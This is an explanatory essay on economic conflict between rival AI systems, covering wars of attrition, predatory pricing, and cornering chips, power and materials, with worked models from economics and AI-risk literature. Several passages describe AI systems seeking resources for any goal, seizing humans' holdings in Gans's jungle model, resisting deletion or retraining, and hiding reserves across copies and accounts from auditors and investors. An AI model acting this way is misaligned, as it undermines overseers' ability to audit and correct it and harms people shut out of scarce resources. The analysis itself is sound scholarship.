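# Economic attrition and resource competition between rival AI systems

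## What counts as economic conflict between AI systems

Economic conflict between AI systems occurs when one system takes economic action to weaken another, even if the action also harms itself. An AI might sell at a loss until a competitor runs out of money, or buy up chips so that nobody else can have them. The rivals are AI systems, or groups of copies of one system, that want incompatible uses of the same resources. Some may act for themselves and others for an owner. Saying that a system "wants" something here means only that it reliably picks the actions that bring it about.

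Few people have written on this exact subject. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) surveys what can go wrong when AI systems interact and calls such risks "understudied". *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) is one of the few economic treatments of competition between superintelligences, meaning AIs far more capable than any human. Most of the usable material comes from the economics of monopoly and price wars, the theory of why states fight, scenarios such as the one by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, and experiments in which present AI agents trade. Much of this material concerns firms, states or fairly simple programs, so applying it to advanced AI requires inference.

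### The systems and their owners

Hammond and colleagues use "advanced AI" to mean increasingly autonomous and powerful agents, and they tend to reserve "agent" for systems that pursue goals without much help. In a market, such a system would need to control a budget, follow an aim over weeks or months, and close deals without a person approving each one.

AI agents already trade million-dollar assets, as Hammond and colleagues note. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), from the payments news site PYMNTS, describes agents that negotiate supplier contracts and close deals at scale, while the companies using them are still working out how much authority to give them. Choudary's *Agents* (2026) describes two consumer assistants, Muse and Instinct, that search and compare offers for a user and will eventually make purchases as well. Wall Street Journal journalists persuaded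 an AI shopkeeper in their newsroom to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). A rival AI with a larger budget could presumably try the same.

Rival AI systems could compete on behalf of their owners or for themselves. In *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics*, Yang and Zhai (2025) expect most agents to be proxies, with an owner who switches them on, pays for their energy, takes the proceeds and eventually retires them. Survival-driven agents would instead hold their own resources and might compete with people. Yang and Zhai think these designs are unlikely to predominate because they are risky and of little use to anyone. This forecast is about what designers will choose to build, so it does not cover an AI that develops goals nobody intended.

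Hammond and colleagues point out that two AI systems can come into conflict even when each is aligned with its owner, if the owners' interests diverge. The owners may be firms competing for the same customers, or states. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a work on AI and national security, treats AI chips as the currency of economic power between countries. It argues that a stock of chips running capable agents can stand in for a skilled workforce, so it predicts that countries with more chips will outcompete the rest.

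Economic conflict between AI systems presupposes that several powerful AIs exist at once. Wu's 2022 dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, defends that assumption against the common view that the first superintelligence would take over. Wu defines multi-AI competition as a situation in which the systems have different goals, each holds only part of the power over the world, and none can destroy or control another. The main argument is that a leading AI would need time to take over, and rivals could use that time to block it, which usually takes less time than becoming the ruler. For example, Hahn and Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first atomic bomb did not explode until July 1945, and even then the United States did not rule the world. Physical limits such as power consumption also slow a leader down. Wu estimates that AlphaGo,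 the Go-playing program of 2016, drew more than 164,000 watts, compared with about 20 for a human player.

Wu adds that people would be safer among several AIs than under one, because rivals might thwart each other's attempts to exterminate humanity. But the argument depends heavily on defining stable competition as competition in which no system can destroy or control another. An AI that can bankrupt its rival, or buy the company that runs it, breaks that condition without using force.

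### Why an AI with almost any goal would want resources

An AI that acts for a firm inherits the firm's interest in money. An AI with goals of its own may also seek money and other resources. The usual argument for this is instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same things because those things are useful for almost any goal. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) illustrates this with a robot that cares only about winning chess games. The robot would want computing power to improve its play and money to buy chess books and hire tutors. It would want these resources early, because it could use them for longer and could keep others out by claiming them first. If others already held them, it would have reason to get them by trade, manipulation or theft.

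In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gives the standard form of the thesis and argues that even AIs with modest goals can always use more resources. An AI that must make exactly 32 paperclips can keep using resources to check that it has made them, and an AI that cares about one small region can keep using them to defend it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that growth might largely remove scarcity as a source of conflict, but notes doubts that AI can bring such rapid change. If Bostrom is right, two AIs with such modest goals would still want more resources even when there was plenty by human standards.

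Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims: that power would help an agent reach its goals, that the agent will pursue power, and that it will do so to the point of catastrophe. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law also matter. Showing that power is useful therefore doesn't prove the other two claims. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, considers an agent whose final goals are chosen at random and shows that there is some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal. But many options can't be ranked by how much power they offer until we know the agent's final goals, and the claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

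Two AIs can ruin each other financially without either seeking control over humanity, so economic conflict requires less than Thorstad's catastrophic version. Wanting money is not enough, however, because an AI must also be willing to pay to make a rival lose. Bostrom is cautious on this point, writing that where other powerful AIs may exist, strategic considerations complicate the reasons for acquiring resources "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend".

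### The jungle model

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) models competition for resources between humans and a strong AI. It adapts the "jungle" economy of Piccione and Rubinstein (2007), in which stronger agents can seize everything weaker agents hold instead of trading for it. Gans ranks humans by strength from 0 to 1 and adds one AI that starts with no resources. Exercising power consumes no resources, and weaker agents cannot band together. If the AI's strength exceeds 1, making it stronger than every human, and it can always use one more unit of resources to further its goal (making paperclips, in the stock example), the only equilibrium is one in which the AI holds everything.

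Gans next lets the AI buy strength. Reaching strength *y* costs *c*(*y*) and lets the AI seize the holdings of everyone weaker than *y*. The AI keeps buying while the holdings of the next person up, *f*(*y*), exceed the cost of the extra strength, *c*′(*y*), provided that what it has already seized can pay for the next step. Suppose humans hold 10 units in all, spread evenly across strengths from 0 to 1, so that *f* = 10 throughout. With *c*(*y*) = 4*y*², the marginal cost 8*y* never reaches 10, so the AI continues to *y* = 1, spends 4 units and keeps 6. With *c*(*y*) = 10*y*², the marginal cost 20*y* reaches 10 at *y* = ½, so the AI seizes 5 units, spends 2.5 and leaves the stronger half of humanity alone.

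An AI might not seize everything even where it would gain from doing so. Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialised goals, and that it needs a specialist AI to gain power. That specialist would be stronger than its maker and have a different goal, so it would take its maker's resources along with everyone else's. A paperclip AI that foresees this expects to make some paperclips without the specialist and none with it, so it leaves the specialist off. It still employs research AIs, which cannot seize anything, and gets its resources through voluntary trade.

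Gans doubts that the maker could simply program the specialist to hand over what it has acquired and stop. The specialist can never be certain that nobody will need it again, and switching itself off is irreversible, so it goes on accumulating power. Gans concedes that the result fails for an AI that can improve itself directly and keep its original goals, because that AI needs no specialist. The result is also doubtful for an AI that gives the job to an exact copy of itself, because it has less to fear from a copy with the same goals.

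Gans's model also has only one AI. If there were a second, the first could no longer count on keeping its paperclips by leaving the specialist off, because the second might switch on its own specialist and take them. Restraint would then depend on each AI expecting the other to hold back too.

### Three ways for AI systems to fail together

Gans counts both clever trading and violence as ways to gain power, so the jungle model does not distinguish fighting from trading. Hammond and colleagues distinguish conflict by the agents' goals and by whether cooperation between them is desirable.

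In *miscoordination*, agents share a goal but fail to act together. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American rules for letting emergency vehicles pass and another on Indian rules. The pair failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. An economic counterpart would be two copies of one AI that bid against each other for the same electricity and drive up their owner's bill. In *collusion*, agents cooperate when others need them to compete. For example, sellers may jointly keep prices high.

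*Conflict* is the failure of agents with different goals to cooperate. Hammond and colleagues apply the word to any outcome, among agents whose interests partly overlap, that is off the Pareto frontier, meaning that another outcome would leave at least one agent better off and none worse off. This definition includes failures that involve no hostility, such as overfishing. In GovSim, a benchmark in which language models share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution, even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. The definition excludes fights, however bitter, between two AIs with completely opposed goals, because any gain to one is a loss to the other and every outcome is therefore already on the Pareto frontier.

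### A test for economic conflict

Under a narrower definition, a purchase, sale, loan or contract, or the refusal of one, is economic conflict if it is worth its cost to an AI only because it harms a rival. Let *b* be the direct benefit, *h* the benefit that comes from the rival's weakness, and *c* the cost, all measured in whatever the AI is after. If *b* is at least *c*, the act is ordinary competition. If *b* is less than *c* but *b* + *h* is at least *c*, it is economic conflict. Customers whom an AI wins with a better product count towards *b*, even though the rival loses them, while *h* includes only the advantage of facing a weaker rival afterwards.

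American antitrust law has a similar test, called the "no-economic-sense" test. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competition And Monopoly*, a report on monopolisation law that the Department withdrew in May 2009, discusses it alongside a "profit-sacrifice" test, which asks whether a firm gave up short-run profit that a less exclusionary course would have earned. The Department rejected the profit-sacrifice test, partly because almost every new factory sacrifices revenue now for sales later. It found the no-economic-sense test useful in some cases but too lenient as the sole rule, because an act that earned one dollar apart from its exclusionary effect could pass while doing enormous damage to competition. This leniency matters less for classifying acts than for punishing them, but it means that an act's passing the test does not show that it is harmless.

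Two questions separate the main kinds of hostile act from ordinary business: does the act go through the market, and would it be profitable even if it didn't harm the rival? The second question applies only to acts that go through the market. Stealing a rival's chips might be profitable even if the rival never missed them, but it would still not be competition.

| Kind of act | Example | Through the market? | Worth its cost without harm to the rival? |
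|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary competition | An AI offers a cheaper service and wins customers | Yes | Yes |
| Economic attrition | An AI sells at a loss until a rival, also losing money, gives up | Yes | No |
| Economic coercion | An AI threatens to cut off a rival's supplies unless it leaves a market | Yes | No |
| Sabotage | An AI corrupts a rival's software | No | Usually not |
| Kinetic conflict | An AI destroys people, machines or buildings | No | Usually not |

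Coercion, unlike attrition, ties a threat to a demand. The AI making the threat prefers getting the concession to carrying out the threat, so if the threat succeeds, the only loss may be what the victim gives up. The threatened act can also be something outside the market. Hammond and colleagues mention hacking another AI to limit its resources or its capacity to operate, which becomes extortion when combined with a demand.

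### Hard cases

Suppose an AI developer buys 100,000 chips for the coming year at $30,000 each and uses only 60,000. It can resell the other 40,000 at the end of the year for $20,000 each, so holding them costs it $400 million. A developer that fears a shortage might be willing to pay $500 million for such a reserve, in which case the purchase is prudent, however much it hurts others. If the reserve is worth only $100 million to the developer, the only effect of spending the other $300 million is to leave a rival short of chips.

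Whether selling below cost counts as economic conflict depends on whether the seller can recover its losses while its rival stays in business. Say an AI service costs $10 a month to supply and sells for $7 in its first year, a loss of $36 per customer. If the seller can then charge $12 for two years despite competition from its rival, it earns $48 and the discount was an investment. If competition would hold the price at $11, it earns back only $24, so the discount is profitable only if the rival leaves the market or becomes too weak to compete.

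Refusing to sell can be harder to judge. A cloud company is competing if it turns a rival away because it needs the chips itself, but not if it leaves them idle so that the rival cannot rent them. Some refusals, though, are profitable and also shut a rival out. In the *Aspen Skiing* case, the Supreme Court held a ski company liable for refusing to deal with a smaller neighbour, and the Court later stressed the company's willingness to forgo short-term profit. In a hypothetical variation from hearing slides published by the U.S. Department of Justice, the refusal increases the company's own ticket sales. The neighbour would be just as badly off, but the refusal would pass a test based on forgone short-term profit.

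Exclusive power contracts raise the same difficulty, since a buyer may value exclusivity precisely because it keeps power from others. Pricing the exclusivity clause separately helps. An AI company that needs 300 megawatts from a 1,000-megawatt power station has good reason to pay for a guaranteed 300. If it pays another $20 million a year for a promise that the station will sell none of the remaining 700 to other AI companies, the extra money buys it no electricity, and the clause fails the test. A company that contracts for all 1,000 megawatts because it needs them passes, even though it shuts its rivals out just as completely. An outsider who reads both contracts cannot tell which one passes without knowing how much power each company needs.

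## Wars of attrition: when draining a rival pays

An AI that sells at a loss until its rival gives up is betting that it can absorb losses for longer. The standard model of such a contest, the war of attrition, comes from biology. In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, Maynard Smith (1974) asked how animals settle disputes over food or territory when neither injures the other and whichever displays longer wins. Economists now use the same model for lobbying and for firms in overcrowded markets.

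### The basic contest

Two sides compete for a prize worth *V*, and the first to quit gets nothing. Each pays *c* a month until one quits, so both spend the same amount. Each side decides only when to give up.

Two rivals cannot be in equilibrium if both plan to quit on the same fixed date. Suppose the prize is worth 100, competing costs each side 10 a month, and both plan to quit after four months. Each has an even chance of winning, so each expects to gain 50 − 40 = 10. But a side that waited a moment longer would win for certain and gain 60. The same incentive exists at later dates, and beyond five months each side expects a loss, so it would do better to quit at the start. Maynard Smith concluded that the only stable strategy is to choose the quitting time at random.

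Levin's lecture notes *Wars of Attrition* (2004) derive how fast each side must quit. A side will randomise only if quitting now and staying a little longer are equally good. Staying for a short time *dt* costs *c* × *dt*, where *c* is the monthly cost. If the rival quits at rate λ, the chance of winning a prize worth *V* in that time is λ × *dt*, so the expected gain is λ*V* × *dt*. Setting the cost equal to the expected gain gives λ = *c*/*V*. This rate is constant, so the chance that a side is still paying after *t* months is e^(−*ct*/*V*).

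With *V* = 100 and *c* = 10, each side quits at a rate of 10% a month. The contest ends when either side quits, which happens at a combined rate of 20% a month, so it lasts five months on average. Each side spends 50 on average, so their combined spending equals the value of the prize. Since each side wins half the time, its expected gain is zero, the same as if it had quit at the start.

Half of the contests end within three and a half months, but about one in seven lasts more than ten months, by which time each side has spent more than the prize is worth. Continuing can still be rational at that point, because the money already spent can't be recovered and the odds and stakes for the next month are the same as they were for the first.

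In general, the average contest lasts *V*/2*c* months and costs each side *V*/2. Halving the monthly cost therefore doubles the average length and leaves the total cost unchanged. Maynard Smith noted that rational players would toss a coin instead, for an expected 50 each, though rivals who could both gain from a deal do not always reach one. A convention can replace the coin. If latecomers always give way to whoever arrived first, contests end at once, and the rule is stable even when arriving first makes nobody stronger.

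### Known and unknown strength

Under the formula, the player who values the prize less is more likely to win. In Levin's example, the cost is 1, and the prize is worth 5 to the first player and 10 to the second. Each player's quitting rate has to keep the other indifferent between quitting and staying in, so the first quits at a rate of 1/10 and the second at 1/5. The first player therefore wins two times out of three. Levin finds this strange and suggests a more realistic equilibrium in which the player who values the prize less drops out immediately.

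Limited reserves lead to the same result. Suppose one AI can pay for twelve months of conflict and its rival for nine, and both know it. In the ninth month the richer AI has no reason to quit, because the rival is about to run out. The rival would waste its money by paying for that month, so it should leave after eight. But then the richer AI has no reason to quit in the eighth month either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. The rival should therefore give up at once, and the richer AI wins without spending anything, even if its reserves would last only one month longer.

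Long contests therefore usually need some uncertainty about reserves or resolve. Suppose each side knows what the prize is worth to itself, but knows only that its rival's value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100. If fighting costs each side 10 a month, Levin's equations imply that a side that values the prize at 50 will hold out for just under two months, and one that values it at 90 will hold out for fourteen. The side that values the prize more always wins, and the two sides together spend an average of 33.

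Fudenberg and Tirole (1986), in *A Theory of Exit in Duopoly*, apply this idea to two firms that each know their own costs but not the other's. The longer a rival stays, the more likely its costs are low, so each firm grows more pessimistic until it leaves. The model has a single equilibrium because it also assumes some chance that a firm's costs are low enough for it to stay forever. Without such an assumption, there may be many equilibria. *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information* (Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero, 2026) shows that contests with private information on both sides generically have a continuum of equilibria, which can differ in how aggressive one side is relative to the other. In those cases the length of the contest depends on what each side expects of its rival, which the theory does not determine.

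Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2010), in *War of Attrition*, tested a simplified version of Fudenberg and Tirole's model on people. A firm earns *R*_D per second while it shares the market and *R*_M once it is alone. At any moment every firm with costs above a threshold *C* has left. If costs are spread evenly upwards from *c*_min and firms discount the future at rate *r*, the threshold falls at a speed of

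*r* × (*C* − *c*_min) × (*C* − *R*_D) / (*R*_M − *C*).

Half of the sessions used *R*_D = 100, *R*_M = 400, *c*_min = 95 and *r* = 1% per second. With these numbers, a player whose costs are 300 should leave after about 9 seconds, and one whose costs are 200 after about 87 seconds. Nearly 200 people played 3,800 contests for money. The player with higher costs left first in 76% of cases, and in nearly all cases when the gap in costs was large. Exit times were centred on the predicted times, although the players presumably did not calculate them.

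Economists disagree about whether a costly fight requires uncertainty. *The Absence of Attrition in a War of Attrition under Complete Information* considers two fully informed players whose returns fluctuate while they fight and who would get different amounts by leaving. It finds no equilibrium of the standard kind in which they waste resources. In *The War of Attrition under Uncertainty*, Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti (2023) construct such an equilibrium for two firms that would get different amounts by liquidating. Known differences in strength therefore make a long fight less likely but do not rule it out.

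Evidence from American cinemas suggests that uncertainty prolongs contests only a little when the prize is shrinking. Takahashi (2013), in *Estimating a War of Attrition*, studied closures between 1949 and 1955, when television was taking the cinemas' audiences. On average, cinemas closed 2.7 years later than they would have if the industry had coordinated closures to maximise its total profit. Only 3.7% of this delay, about five weeks, arose because cinemas didn't know one another's costs. The rest arose because each cinema stayed open while it covered its own costs, even when closing would have helped its competitors more than it hurt its owner. Takahashi estimates that uncertainty would have delayed closures by about a year if demand had held steady, because the surviving cinema could have profited from its rivals' exit for longer. Two AIs fighting over a growing market would be closer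 to the case of steady demand.

### Price wars and the long purse

The best-studied wars of attrition between firms are cases of predatory pricing. A predator cuts its prices until its prey leaves the market, then raises them to recover the losses. According to the "long purse" argument, the richer firm wins because it can bear losses for longer. The economist Lester Telser examined the idea in *Cutthroat Competition and the Long Purse* (1966). But if everyone is rational and well informed, the prey will raise enough cash in advance to survive, and a predator that foresees this will not start a price war.

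McGee's *Predatory Price Cutting* (1958) had already disputed the most famous supposed example of predatory pricing, Rockefeller's Standard Oil. To hold a price down, a predator must serve the customers it attracts. A firm with 75% of the market and the same unit costs as its rivals sells three times as much as all of them together, so it loses about three times as much. The rivals can also shut down for a while, leave the predator with all the unprofitable business and reopen when prices rise. Even if they go bankrupt, somebody can buy their plants and restart production.

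McGee argued that buying rivals would be cheaper than fighting a price war. If the war would cost the predator $75 million a month for six months, the predator could instead offer its rivals up to $450 million more than their businesses are worth and begin collecting monopoly profits immediately. Standard Oil bought 123 refineries, and McGee found little evidence in the trial record that it had driven refiners out by cutting prices.

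Size can also be a handicap in a declining industry. Ghemawat and Nalebuff (1985) found that when firms have the same unit costs, the larger firm leaves first. The small firm could make money alone in a market that has become too small for the large one, so the large one cannot expect to outlast it. Economies of scale can reverse the result, but only if they give the large firm a surprisingly big cost advantage.

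The case against predation also assumes that lenders will keep funding an efficient firm during a price war. Bolton and Scharfstein (1990), in *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting*, explained why they might not. Investors discipline managers by threatening to stop funding a firm that performs badly, which gives a rival a reason to make it perform badly. Investors could soften the threat to discourage predators, but managers would then have less reason to perform well. The best contract is a compromise that leaves the firm somewhat exposed to predation.

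*Predatory Pricing*, a legal and economic study by Bolton, Brodley and Riordan, examines the problem from the lender's side. A bank sees that a borrower is losing money but may be unable to tell whether a price war or bad management is to blame. Even if it could tell, proving the cause in court would be expensive and uncertain, so the bank cannot usefully promise to keep lending only if predation caused the losses. This kind of predatory pricing works when the target needs outside money, its funding depends on early results, and a price war would damage those results enough to endanger the funding. The predator must also know about this dependence and have cash of its own or much better access to credit.

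Bolton and colleagues apply these conditions to a cable television company that entered the market in Sacramento, California. The company started with $6 million, enough to reach 5,000 homes in a market of 400,000, and planned to borrow the rest. The existing monopoly cut its prices drastically. After eight months the entrant stopped connecting customers, and eventually it abandoned nearly $5 million of investment. Its owners were rich but did not want to risk more of their own money. The entrant sued for predatory pricing, and the two sides settled for $12 million.

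Studies differ on how common such cases are. According to Bolton and colleagues, Roland Koller found attempts at predation in 7 of 23 well-documented court cases, and 4 of those attempts succeeded. Zerbe and Cooper later found predatory pricing in 27 of 40 cases. Both counts leave out victims who settled or sold their businesses before trial.

Pricing software may weaken McGee's objections. Leslie (2023), in *Predatory Pricing Algorithms*, argues that a predator can now identify its rivals' customers and offer the low price only to them. If a predator has 750 of a market's 1,000 customers and offers everyone a price $1 below cost, it loses $750 a month and its rivals lose $250, assuming nobody switches. If only the rivals' customers get the offer, the predator loses at most $250 a month, and it loses nothing if the rivals match the price and keep their customers. Cheng and Nowag (2023), in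 *Algorithmic Predation and Exclusion*, add that charging customers different prices makes it easier to recover the losses afterwards.

Learning programs can discover predatory pricing without being instructed to. *Algorithmic Predation* (Pieroth, Petersen and Bichler, 2025) simulated three sellers that set prices over four rounds, while customers gradually moved to the cheaper ones. Two sellers had unit costs of 0.8. When the third had costs of 0.51, it learned to price close to cost at first, drove out one rival by the third round and then raised its price, as did the remaining rival. When costs were similar, all three stayed. The rules barred selling below cost, so the predator gave up profit instead of taking losses. The experiment is good evidence that software can learn to exclude a rival, but little evidence about endurance, because sellers had no reserves to run down and left automatically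 once their demand fell too low.

### How AI traits change endurance

An AI may differ from a human manager in how much it values the prize, what it loses in each month of fighting and what its rival can learn about it. It also has to play well. *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) reports tests in which language-model agents played a war of attrition with equal, publicly known values. Agents without a reflection stage did about as well as the original model, even after further training. The predictions below are for AIs that reason better than those agents.

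More patient rivals fight longer because they value future monopoly profits more. Morgan (2005), in *Supplemental Notes on Wars of Attrition*, treats the prize as the present value of those profits. If the winner will earn 10 a month forever, the prize is worth 1,000 at a discount rate of 1% a month and 500 at 2%. When fighting costs 10 a month, the average contest lasts 50 months at the lower rate and 25 at the higher. In the model Oprea and colleagues tested, halving the discount rate *r* also doubles every waiting time.

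A patient AI might still discount the future heavily if the prize could vanish. Oprea and colleagues made their players impatient by giving each round a 1% chance per second of ending. Suppose an AI discounts at 1% a month but also sees a 5% chance each month that a new model will make the market worthless. The prize is then worth about 167, and the average contest lasts just over eight months. Fast technical progress could therefore cancel most of the effect of patience.

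An AI does not get hungry, and one that acts for itself has no voters to answer to. This lowers the cost of holding out, which lengthens the contest. If the monthly cost falls from 10 to 5 and the prize stays at 100, the average contest lasts ten months instead of five, though each side still spends 50. But an AI still has to pay for electricity and chips, and chips tied up in a price war could be earning money elsewhere. That lost income should count as much as a direct loss, and Oprea and colleagues found that people quit at similar times in both cases. If the AI acts for a government, voters matter again because they pay for the war.

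Insolvency may be less final for an AI than for a firm. Somebody can store a copy of a bankrupt company's model for very little money and run it again when prices rise. McGee made a similar point about skilled staff. "Short of murder", a predator could keep them from reappearing only by hiring them, retiring them or giving them a share. If copies can come back, defeat does less damage and the winner cannot count on keeping its monopoly. Both effects make the prize smaller, which shortens the contest. If the prize falls from 100 to 60, for example, the average length falls from five months to three.

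A stored copy of a model, however, can't compete until it has chips, customers and funding. Bolton and colleagues raise the same difficulty about a failed firm's assets. There may be too few of them to support a viable business, and a buyer may struggle to find investors who aren't afraid of another price war. Creditors could also sell the model to the winner, who might delete or retrain it. An AI with its own goals would have reason to fight harder to avoid that, so the prospect of insolvency could prolong a contest if the AI expected its rival to get the copies.

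If AIs can prove their reserves, the weaker side can quit at once. An announcement alone is useless because, as Maynard Smith pointed out, if contestants could win by announcing how long they would last, all of them would say they would go on forever. An AI might instead open its accounts to a trusted auditor or to a copy of its rival. Those with large reserves would want to do this, so rivals could treat a refusal as a sign of weakness.

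Hiding reserves lengthens the contest, since the rival can learn about them only by waiting. An AI with money in many accounts and copies on many rented machines might be very hard to audit. Even complete accounts would not show how much the AI wants the prize or whether anyone would lend it more. Nobody knows whether advanced AI will make reserves easier to prove or easier to hide, so its net effect on the length of these contests is unclear.

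An AI might also be able to bind itself to keep fighting, perhaps by letting code it cannot change set its prices. Leslie argues that pricing algorithms can already commit themselves in ways that people cannot. Levin's notes analyse a contest in which each player might be a type that never quits. With the usual prize of 100 and cost of 10 a month, suppose one AI has a 10% chance of being bound and its rival a 1% chance. In the only equilibrium, the rival has a 90% chance of giving up immediately. The first AI would need about 23 months of fighting to prove that it was bound, and the rival would need about 46 if it had no chance of giving up at the start.

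One-sided binding therefore shortens the contest if the other side believes in it. If each AI has a 10% chance of being bound, neither gives up at the start, and there is a 1% chance that both are bound and fight until their money runs out. Binding also achieves little against a rival that ignores it. Maynard Smith argued that even a truthful announcement of staying power brings no advantage against opponents who go on choosing their quitting times at random. A developer who expected such threats could build an AI that ignored them, but it would have some expensive fights with opponents that really were bound.

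Dependence on human lenders and owners usually shortens the contest. An AI that runs a young company depends on the company's investors, and a richer rival can try to frighten them off, as in Sacramento. Investors who could inspect every decision an AI manager had made might be able to tell a price war from bad management and keep paying, which would lengthen the contest. But investors who suspected the AI of pursuing its own goals would have good reason to release money in smaller amounts and cut it off sooner. An AI that controlled its own capital could keep fighting after human investors would have stopped paying.

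## Cornering chips, energy and raw materials

A price war weakens a rival by cutting its income. An AI can also raise its rival's costs by making the chips, power or materials the rival needs scarce or expensive. The extreme case is a corner, where one buyer controls enough of a good's available supply to set its price or deny it to others. Most of what economists know about corners comes from markets for grain, cotton and metals, where the cornerers wanted to make money. An AI that only wants to deprive its rival of a good could succeed even if it lost money on the corner.

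### How a corner works

A classic corner exploits futures contracts, which are promises to deliver a fixed quantity of a good at a fixed place and date. *Squeezes, Corpses, and the Anti-Manipulation Provisions of the Commodity Exchange Act* (Pirrong, 1994) reports that traders cancel about 95% of these contracts by making an opposite trade before delivery. A cornerer buys contracts, and often the goods as well, until it has claims on more than the sellers can easily supply. Then it demands delivery. Once the sellers use up local stocks, they have to bring in more from farther away and outbid the people who would have used it, so each extra unit costs more than the last. If the normal price is $8 but the next unit would cost $10 to deliver, sellers will pay up to $10 to get out of a contract.

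Suppose a trader has bought contracts for 100 units at $8 each. It takes delivery of 40 units and lets the sellers settle the contracts for the other 60 at $10 each, for a profit of $120. It still has to sell the 40 units, and the high price has drawn more supply into the market. Traders call this problem "burying the corpse". If the price falls to $6, the trader loses $80 on the 40 units and ends up $40 ahead. If it falls below $5, the corner loses money overall.

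*The Economics of Commodity Market Manipulation* (Pirrong, 2017) counts 124 corners and similar squeezes in the United States between 1867 and 1921. During two cotton corners early in the twentieth century, English mills shipped their cotton back across the Atlantic to sell it, and it returned to England when the corners ended. Corners of wheat in 1898 and propane in 2004 failed because more of each commodity arrived than the cornerers had expected.

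Cornering also requires secrecy. Sellers who saw a corner coming would charge the cornered price from the start, and the buyer would have nothing to gain. Large, busy markets with small delivery points are therefore the most exposed. In 1989 the firm Ferruzzi built a position in Chicago soybeans five times as large as the deliverable supply, yet its trades made up less than 1% of the volume in that contract. An AI that traded through many copies and accounts might be even harder to spot.

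An AI can deny a good to its rival by buying it, or contracting for future output, and holding it back. It doesn't need to use futures or squeeze other traders. For this to work, the rival must lack a decent substitute and supply has to be slow to expand, since a high price will otherwise bring more of the good to market. The good has to be storable, or the contracts have to bind suppliers for long enough to matter. The AI also needs enough money to pay for stock that earns nothing.

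A buyer with a believable use for the goods has an advantage in cornering a market. Pirrong (2021), in *Great Expectations*, points out that if people know a cornerer will resell, they can part with local stocks cheaply, because the goods will soon be back on the market. If they think the buyer will use the goods up, the cost of supplying that buyer rises from the first unit. An AI developer that says it needs a million chips may therefore move the price more than a speculator who buys the same number.

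### The Hunt brothers' silver

The best-known attempt to corner a commodity in the last fifty years lasted a few months. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that Nelson Bunker Hunt and William Herbert Hunt, two very rich Texans, and six other defendants allegedly acquired more than 100 million ounces of silver. The price rose from less than $11 an ounce in September 1979 to $50 in mid-January 1980, and fell back below $11 by the end of March.

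The timeline in *The Hunt Family Silver Venture* shows that by mid-December 1979, contracts for delivery between February and May covered 3.4 times the free stocks of silver. Refining fees rose from 10 cents an ounce to $4, which suggests that refiners could not keep up with the metal that high prices were bringing in. On 7 January the main exchange limited deliveries to 500 contracts a month. Two weeks later, according to the ABA Journal's *A Tale of Two Silver Markets*, it adopted rules that in effect required the Hunts to sell. Their sales pushed the price down, so their lenders demanded more cash, and they had to sell more. The two brothers lost more than $1 billion and endangered a major brokerage house, according to the regulator's charges reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Hunt Brothers Accused of Manipulating Silver Futures in ’79 and ’80*.

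A Cato Institute book review relates a revisionist account in which the brothers bought silver to protect against inflation rather than to corner the market, and Pirrong doubts that their buying was purely a classic corner. The ABA Journal puts their holdings at more than 69% of the world's silver, while other accounts put them at about a third of the silver in private hands. Whatever the motive, the buying raised the price more than fourfold for a few weeks and badly hurt people who had sold silver they didn't have. The episode ended because the exchange could change its rules. American regulators can also force a trader to sell, or set the price at which everyone must settle. Buyers mostly get AI chips and memory by private contract, where no exchange can intervene this way, so a government would need slower legal tools to break up a hoard.

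### Raising a rival's costs

An AI may be able to weaken its rivals without cornering a market. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) showed that a firm can profit from making an input more expensive for everyone, itself included, if its rivals suffer more. Rivals with higher costs immediately cut their output and raise their prices, so the attacker gains even if nobody leaves the market, and it doesn't need the large cash reserves that a price war requires. In one case they cite, a large coal producer allegedly encouraged the miners' union to push up wages throughout the industry. Smaller mines used more labour per ton, so the higher wages hurt them more.

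Their model has one large firm and many small rivals. At its current output, the large firm gains if the price of its product rises by more than its own average cost. The part of the rivals' cost increase that passes into the price is

1 / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × ε_s)).

Here σ is the large firm's market share, ε is the elasticity of customers' demand, and ε_s is the elasticity of the rivals' supply. An elasticity is the percentage change in quantity when the price changes by 1%. With σ = 50%, ε = 0.5 and ε_s = 1, half of the increase passes through, so an input price that adds $10 to the rivals' unit costs adds $5 to the price of the product.

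If the large firm makes 60% of the input itself, its costs rise by only $4, so it gains $1 on every unit it sells, before subtracting the cost of any extra purchases it made to push up the input price. Salop and Scheffman (1986), in *Cost-Raising Strategies*, conclude that such a firm might even buy the input for more than it would cost to make.

Google is in a similar position. It holds about 25% of all AI computing power sold since 2022, according to *Who owns the world's compute?*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. About three quarters of Google's share comes from chips it designs itself, while the other big cloud companies rely mainly on Nvidia. A rise in Nvidia's prices would therefore raise Google's costs less than its competitors'. A rise in memory prices would still affect Google, because its own chips need memory too. This is not evidence that Google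 has tried to raise anyone's costs.

Salop and Scheffman also say that a firm is clearly "overbuying" an input when it pays more for the last unit than that unit adds to the value of its output. In one of their examples, the firm has no use for the input, but buying it is still profitable because rivals produce less and the price of the firm's product rises. The equivalent for chips would be buying processors at peak prices and leaving them idle.

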